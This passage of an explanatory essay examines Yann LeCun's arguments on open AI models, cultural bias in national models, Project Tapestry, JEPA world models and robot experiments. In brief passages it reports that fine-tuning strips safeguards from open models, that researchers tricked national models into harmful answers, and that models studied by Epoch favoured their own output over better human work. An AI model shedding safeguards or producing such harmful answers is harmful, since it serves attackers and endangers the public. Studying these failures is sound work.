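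Another survey asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53 per cent of respondents called it somewhat or very good, compared with 17 per cent in the United States. Sarvam-M, a leading Indian model, gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, and Llama gave it 99 per cent. Few people would want an assistant to favour military rule because most of its users did. LeCun's comparison with the press does not require that either, since he wants many assistants with different outlooks, not one that copies the national average. But an Indian model adds little variety when its answers are even more one-sided against military rule than American opinion is.

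Agarwal and colleagues also compared four of the Indian models with the general models they were based on. On questions about Indian customs, three of the four did worse than the originals. Sarvam-M scored 79 per cent, compared with 81 for its original, and Gajendra scored 45, compared with 57. In a separate experiment, 115 Indians wrote short essays about subjects such as their favourite festival, some with AI suggestions. Suggestions from both Sarvam-M and GPT-4o made the writing more Westernised or exotic. Apart from GPT-4o, most of the models were small, and none is among the strongest today. The results nonetheless suggest that fine-tuned models largely keep the effects of the original developer's data and choices.

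LeCun accepts much of this. He told the UN that "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system". He has also changed his emphasis since 2024, when he told TIME that people would have to train models "or at least" fine-tune them. *Project Tapestry*, the AI Alliance's page about an international training project he advises, quotes him as saying of today's open models, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." On this newer view, people in many countries need to take part in the main training run as well as in fine-tuning.

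### Misuse and the RAND report

Perrigo asked LeCun about people who would use a powerful open model to do harm. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account or repair a weak safeguard. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can do none of this, and users can remove many of the safeguards by fine-tuning it.

LeCun's first answer, that current models added almost nothing to a Google search, rested on the RAND report. Its researchers had compared teams planning a biological attack with an LLM and teams using only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. That was a reasonable argument about the models of early 2024, but it is now out of date. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that leading models could give practical help with laboratory work, including advice on why a procedure had failed. Comparing them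 to a search engine is therefore no longer fair, though this does not prove that a novice would succeed in making a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced special safeguards because they could no longer rule out that some models would help a novice do so.

His position had barely changed by June 2026, when he told the UN that the dangers were "very widely overstated". Richardson reports that he distinguished between obtaining a recipe and building a weapon. This is a better argument than the one about Google, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and skill. It is weaker for hacking, where the finished program can be the weapon. LeCun had told TIME that models could not invent new things, but he now made an exception for coding and mathematics. The following month, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws.

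LeCun's second answer concerned the more capable systems of the future. He said wide release would speed up progress so that "the bad guys always trail behind". If someone built a badly behaved AI, he argued, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, as police or armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies rely on a monopoly of force, which would not exist in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own "insanely powerful weapons" even though the police have a legal monopoly. Perrigo asked whether that was going well, and LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

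LeCun did not refute Perrigo's point in that exchange. Police can cope with armed citizens partly because the state can bring far greater force, whereas open release gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day. LeCun needs another reason to think defenders would be ahead. One is that well-meaning people and institutions have far more computing power, so they can run many more copies. This helps most in cybersecurity, because defenders can search their own software for flaws and repair them. It helps less against a new disease, because making and distributing a vaccine would take months even if an AI designed it in a day. A company with a closed model can also let defenders use it first.

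Adapting models to local needs may create further risks. Chae and colleagues tried to trick national models into giving harmful answers and concluded that the models' developers had often missed even basic safety standards.

LeCun compares restrictions on open models to attempts to limit the printing press. At the 2026 VivaTech fair in Paris, he accused companies such as Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. At the UN, he called blocking the technology "medieval obscurantism". The printing press comparison fits LLMs as he describes them, as a means of spreading existing knowledge, but it fits agents that can break into computers much less well.

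The cultural argument does not by itself require developers to release the most dangerous models openly. An assistant that gives medical advice in Wolof does not need an expert hacker's skills, so a developer could release moderately capable models and restrict the strongest. But LeCun told the UN that "people will just use the best system that's around". If he is right, people in Senegal will choose a clearly better closed model over a local one, and openness will protect cultural diversity only if open models keep up with the best closed ones.

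### From Meta to Project Tapestry

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, LeCun described open models that people would train together "in a distributed fashion with data centers spread across the world". Each data centre could keep its own data confidential while contributing to a common model. He later told the UN that he had tried to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important part, "but that didn't quite fly".

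Meta had once been the obvious source of open models. According to French Tech Journal, its leaders argued every week over whether to release Llama 2, with LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, pushing for it, until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. In 2025 Zuckerberg created a new group, TBD Lab, and LeCun's old laboratory had to work towards the new group's short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. LeCun left and founded AMI Labs. French Tech Journal described Meta in 2026 as having "clammed up" and Chinese laboratories as leading in open models. Anyone who had downloaded Llama could still use it, but those who had counted on Meta to keep releasing its best work had to look elsewhere.

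By February 2026, speakers at the World Governments Summit in Dubai were praising the Chinese alternatives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called them "just superb", as Business Today reported. Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, said that governments could "claim sovereignty and claim ownership of the model" by running an open one on their own infrastructure. He was also describing his company's business, since Alibaba releases its Qwen models openly and earns money from the cloud computing that people use to train and run models, as he told the summit (World Governments Summit, 2026). A government that adopts Qwen can keep running it without Alibaba's permission, but has no more say in how Alibaba trains the next version than it had in how Meta trained Llama.

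Project Tapestry is meant to give it that say. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched the project on 8 April with LeCun as chief science adviser. It would work as follows:

1. Each partner receives a copy of the same base model.
2. It trains that copy on its own computers, using data that stays there.
3. It sends the changed weights, but not the data, to be merged with those of the other partners.
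4. The partners receive the merged model and repeat the process.

At the end, any partner can adapt the shared model into a version it fully owns. Exchanging weights spares a country from handing over its archives, but it does not keep the data perfectly secret, because models can memorise parts of their training data and others may be able to extract those parts.

LeCun promoted the plan in his speech at UN headquarters on 23 June. He said that a worldwide open effort could outperform the proprietary systems, and that the result would speak all the world's languages and understand all its value systems, at least at a basic level. As a precedent, he cited companies' switch in the early 2000s from proprietary internet servers to cheap hardware and open-source software. But training a leading LLM takes far more computing power than writing software, which volunteers can do on ordinary computers.

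The project has so far delivered a proof of concept. The AI Alliance says that by 1 September, four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. The partners included BharatGen, an Indian company, and Monash University in Australia. Sites continued training locally when another site lost its connection. The trials also revealed practical problems. Halving the number of times the sites merged their weights, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. If that happened in a larger run, the richest partners might shape the shared model most.

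The most awkward finding was that further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. Tapestry aimed to close this gap in its next stage, scheduled for September to November 2026. The finding is also a reason for caution about the survey experiments on Indian models, since a model's answers to a questionnaire may be weak evidence of how it treats its users.

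When the journalist Steven Levy asked at VivaTech when Tapestry would happen, LeCun said, "It's happening now," and pointed to national models from Switzerland, the UAE and India. But their developers trained those models separately, and the Swiss one, Apertus, did poorly on INCLUDE-2.0. Tapestry's roadmap has a small base model due by the end of 2026, and the AI Alliance had not announced one by early November. The partners would start trying to match the leading models in summer 2027 at the earliest, if they can find enough computing power, data and money.

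## Whether human-level AI needs something other than language models

The models that Project Tapestry's partners hope to train would still be language models, which LeCun does not believe lead to human-level intelligence. Onstage in Dubai, he said that such intelligence was far away and compared current AI unfavourably with cats and dogs. He gave his reasons in the TIME interview and, in more technical detail, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

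### The four missing abilities

On the podcast, LeCun named four abilities that people and animals have and that LLMs lack or have only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.

Understanding the physical world includes knowing that a bottle will fall if you open your hand, and that a push that moves the bottle will probably not move the table. Persistent memory means keeping what you learn. An LLM's weights stop changing when training ends, so it retains nothing from a conversation unless other software saves notes and adds them to a later prompt. LeCun had spoken to TIME about working memory, which holds information during a task.

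LeCun uses "reasoning" to mean working on a problem for as long as it requires. In Geneva in July 2025, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he explained that an LLM runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it must answer yes or no, it therefore uses as much computation on an easy question as on a hard one. Planning means imagining the results of possible actions and choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

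Developers had already worked around the fixed computation when LeCun spoke in Geneva. A model can write out thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before it answers, and each token adds computation. His yes-or-no example applies only to a model that has to answer immediately.

LeCun chose the cat as a first target because it has no language but has much of what he thinks LLMs lack. He told Fridman that engineers who combine vision with language too early use language "as a crutch" for a weak vision system. He told TIME that machines would have to pass through simpler forms of intelligence before reaching the human level. Evolution followed that order, but engineers may not have to. LeCun himself said at an Indian summit in February 2026 that intelligence has no single scale, and that machines already beat people at a growing number of narrow tasks, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside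 Conversation* (2026). An AI system can find proofs better than most mathematicians and still be worse than a cat at judging a jump.

### The four-year-old and the internet

To show how little LLMs learn from text, LeCun gave TIME a calculation that he has repeated many times. It compares the public text on the internet with what a four-year-old has seen:

text: 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

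vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

The child has received about 58 times as much data as the text contains, a ratio LeCun rounded to 50, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the text. TIME also printed "60,000 hours", probably because somebody misheard "sixteen" as "sixty". A four-year-old has been alive for only about 35,000 hours, and using 60,000 would raise the ratio to 216.

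LeCun concluded that people get most of their knowledge by observing and handling the world, and that AI trained on text alone will never catch up. His figures are rough, and the gap he gives between the information a child takes in and the information an LLM is trained on has varied. In Geneva he said only that the child had taken in as much information as the biggest LLMs.

The larger problem is that bytes measure the size of a signal, not how much anyone can learn from it. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a white wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes. A page explaining that germs cause disease takes up only a few thousand bytes, yet it contains something people took centuries to discover.

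Perrigo made a similar objection, that text encodes the history of human knowledge while a small child's vision provides only basic information about the world. LeCun replied that most knowledge is not in text but is common sense that people acquire before they can speak, and he blamed its absence for LLMs' stupid mistakes. When Fridman objected that language is already compressed, LeCun agreed but counted this against language. He said that systems that learn by prediction need redundancy, because they discover structure by using one part of the data to predict another. For example, if half of a ball is behind a box, the visible half helps to predict the rest.

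This is a good reason to think video contains plenty to learn from, but it doesn't show that text contains too little. LeCun accepts that learning by prediction has so far worked far better on text than on video.

People blind from birth receive none of the visual data in his calculation, yet they are as intelligent as anyone else. Judging from his Geneva remarks, LeCun would answer that touch and hearing also connect intelligence to reality. That is reasonable, but those senses carry much less data than sight, so he would have to give up the argument from volume. He could still argue from the kind of data. A child pushes, drops and grips things and finds out what happens, and written descriptions are a poor substitute for that.

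### World models and JEPA

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described the system he would build instead. Its central part is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change:

next state = f(current state, action)

The idea is not only his. Fortune (2026) traces many current world-model projects to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

The obvious way to learn such a model is to predict the next frame of a video, but this is harder than predicting the next token of text. An LLM chooses from a finite list of tokens and can give each one a probability. A small frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colours at 256 levels each, has 256^196,608 possible versions, too many to give each one a probability. Most of the differences between them don't matter. If a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict the texture of the carpet, and a robot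 rarely needs to. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had worked on video prediction for about ten years, and called their attempts to learn good descriptions by reconstructing images and video "a complete failure".

JEPA, his alternative, predicts a description of the missing part. For video it works as follows:

1. The software hides parts of a clip.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns the visible parts into numbers that describe them.
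3. A second encoder does the same for the complete clip.
4. A predictor uses the first description to guess how the second encoder describes the hidden parts.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the guess and the actual description.

The encoders determine which information is kept, so they can represent leaves moving in the wind without representing the path of each leaf. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity without using the position of every molecule.

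The system could also make its predictions perfect but useless by giving every clip the same description. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *V-JEPA 2* by training only the first encoder directly and letting the second encoder's weights slowly follow those of the first.

### Planning with objectives and constraints

According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the full 2022 design has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes actions. The world model predicts the results of those actions, and a cost module scores those results. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator that sets up the rest for each task.

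Suppose a robot has to move a cup 30 centimetres to the left, past a glass, and must keep the cup at least 5 centimetres from the glass. The world model might make these predictions:

| Plan | Final distance from target | Smallest gap between cup and glass |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the cup alone | 30 cm | 15 cm |
| Slide the cup straight across | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Lift the cup over the glass | 1 cm | 6 cm |

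Sliding the cup would get closest to the target but break the safety constraint, so the robot chooses to lift it. It makes the first small movement, looks again and makes a new plan. This is a simple example of objective-driven AI. Engineers call the method model predictive control, and LeCun told Fridman that they have used it to plan rocket trajectories since the 1960s.

The robot checks its constraint against a prediction, so if the model misjudges the height of the glass, the robot may knock it over while following the constraint. A better world model would reduce this problem, which is separate from the loopholes that worry Bengio.

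Long plans are much harder. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. He would first plan to reach the airport and catch a flight, then break the trip to the airport into finding a taxi, leaving the building and getting up from his chair. Nobody could plan the whole journey as a series of muscle movements. He told Fridman that nobody knew how to train an AI system to learn all these levels of description.

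Fridman suggested that an LLM could handle the top of this hierarchy, such as booking the ticket, while something like JEPA handled the movements. LeCun agreed that LLMs could do the high-level planning if they had been trained on such plans. So even in 2024 he wanted to keep language models and put them on top of a system that understands the physical world.

### Robot experiments

V-JEPA 2 is the best-documented test of the proposal. Assran and colleagues, who include LeCun, trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arm's movements. Without further training, they used the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, to control arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data.

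The researchers gave the system a picture of the desired result. At each step, it tested possible movements in the world model and picked the one whose predicted outcome best matched the picture. It then carried out that movement and looked again. The researchers compared the system with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements, in ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The table gives the average success rates.

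| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also tried Cosmos, Nvidia's system for generating video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed the pick-and-place tasks. This supports LeCun's claim that planning with abstract descriptions is more practical than generating every pixel.

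The robot arm's abilities were still far short of a cat's. In the comparison with Cosmos, the system planned only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the result, so people had done the longer-range planning. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

The results also raise a problem for the data comparison. A million hours of video is more than 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake. The clips were short and had low resolution, but if the amount of visual data were the main obstacle, the system should have been much better at picking up boxes. The child's advantage may come from acting on the world, or from a better way of learning that nobody has yet found.

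In *V-JEPA 2.1* (March 2026), Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues trained a successor with up to 2 billion parameters on 163 million images and videos, most of them still images. The earlier version had captured local detail, such as the outlines of objects, poorly, so they made the new model predict descriptions of the visible parts of a clip as well as the hidden ones. Grasping success on real robot arms improved by 20 per cent.

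Research at Apple complicates LeCun's case against predicting pixels. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained an encoder by pixel prediction, the kind of training he had called a failure. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict the encoder's descriptions, which follows LeCun's approach. A robot's world model built on the result succeeded 89 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for one built on V-JEPA 2.

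LeCun now pursues the idea at AMI Labs. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that the company, then less than three months old, had raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, who valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. AMI Labs does not seem to have made public any robot results comparable to Meta's. According to a short summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), TechCrunch in September described world-model companies such as AMI Labs as keeping many secrets. The company may be too young to have much to show. But LeCun told Manyika that unpublished work is not research, "because you can fool yourself", and by that standard his company's approach remains untested.

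### Mathematics, software and the physical world in 2026

In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that AI systems could not really reason, could not invent new things and could plan only things they had been trained on. All three claims are now wrong for mathematics and software.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November and was also found with AI. No model could have retrieved these solutions from its training data, because they did not exist yet. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months,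 more than between 1992 and 2025.

METR's report of 20 November 2026 is relevant to whether language models can plan. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour on METR's tasks, which were mostly software. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A task that would take a person more than three working days has many steps that depend on one another, so a model that completes it is either planning or doing something that serves the same purpose.

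LeCun has gradually come to treat such results as an exception. In Geneva in 2025, he called mathematics and perhaps coding a special case, because people do that thinking on paper. In India in February 2026, he said that LLMs were mostly information retrieval systems, but that code and some mathematics gave "the impression" of going beyond that. In Seoul in October, he stated the exception outright, as 박 reported.

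In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun gave a better explanation of the exception than the one about paper. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from the results without a person grading each one. Elsewhere people have to judge the answers, and he said covering every possible question this way becomes "ridiculously expensive". If so, AI should improve fastest where a machine can check the answer.

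The research group Epoch AI's results of 17 November 2026 fit this fairly well. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are failures of judgement, which is difficult to check automatically. But this was one organisation's demanding standard, and two of the models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may be temporary.

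LeCun's case is strongest for the physical world. Fortune reported in May that he still calls language systems "completely helpless" there. He asked his Indian audience why AI can pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads when there are no domestic robots. He told Fridman that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noticed decades ago that chess is easier for computers than grasping an object.

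LeCun exaggerated when he told the same audience that "we don't even have self-driving cars". Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. His narrower point, that no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice as a 17-year-old can, is still true. *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) quotes him as saying that existing autonomous vehicles "cheat". The cars also still have trouble with unusual situations. In November California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars.

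These shortcomings show that current robots lack something, but not that JEPA will supply it. More data from robots, better hands or another kind of world model might fix them instead. How much the shortcomings matter also depends on what counts as human-level AI. If it must match people at everything, including housework, LeCun is right that it has not arrived. But an AI that surpassed people at research and office work would still change the world even if it could not load a dishwasher, and his argument gives much less reason to think that such an AI is far off.

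### Whether these systems are still LLMs

LeCun could reply that the systems of 2026 are not the LLMs he was talking about. Developers still first train a network to predict text, but then they add reinforcement learning and let the model write out long chains of reasoning, run programs and try many solutions. LeCun told Manyika that a "pure LLM" does no search, and that systems which generate many candidates and choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs".

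On this reading, LeCun was partly right in 2024. Perrigo had asked him whether training LLMs with more computing power and data would lead to AGI. The leading companies have since added much more than computing power and data, and predicting text was not enough to produce the results in mathematics.

But he also argued that progress would require a different foundation. He told Manyika that search should take place in an abstract space "instead of" in language. Companies' models built on text prediction search largely by writing tokens, and this has worked extremely well in mathematics. LeCun also told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. A program that runs a model's code and returns the errors is a small simulated reality, so reinforcement learning with such programs may give LLMs some of the experience he said they lacked.

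In Geneva he went further and said that "something will get there", but that people would no longer be able to call it an LLM. Unless he says in advance which changes would mean a model is no longer an LLM, no success can count as evidence against his claim. A fairer test is whether the first human-level system develops from a network that predicts tokens or from one that predicts abstract descriptions of the world. So far, predicting tokens has produced nearly all the striking results, while predicting abstract descriptions has led to promising but limited robot experiments.

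### LeCun's timelines

LeCun has always believed that machines will eventually match people in every domain. In early 2024 he told TIME only that human-level AI was "not just around the corner". In Geneva the following year he said it might arrive within a decade. According to the transcript of that session, five years was the shortest time he could imagine for being "on a good path" to it, and he thought it would probably take more than ten. Digital Watch's summary, however, gives his estimate as five to ten years.

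In February 2026, the moderator in India asked LeCun, then 65, whether people would create the smartest mind humanity has ever known within their lifetimes. "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine," he said, according to Digital Watch. That sounds later than his Geneva estimate, although the question set a higher bar than human-level AI. He has not shortened his public forecasts as AI has improved. This is consistent with his view that the recent successes don't lead to human-level AI, but it also means two years of unexpectedly fast progress have done little to change his mind.
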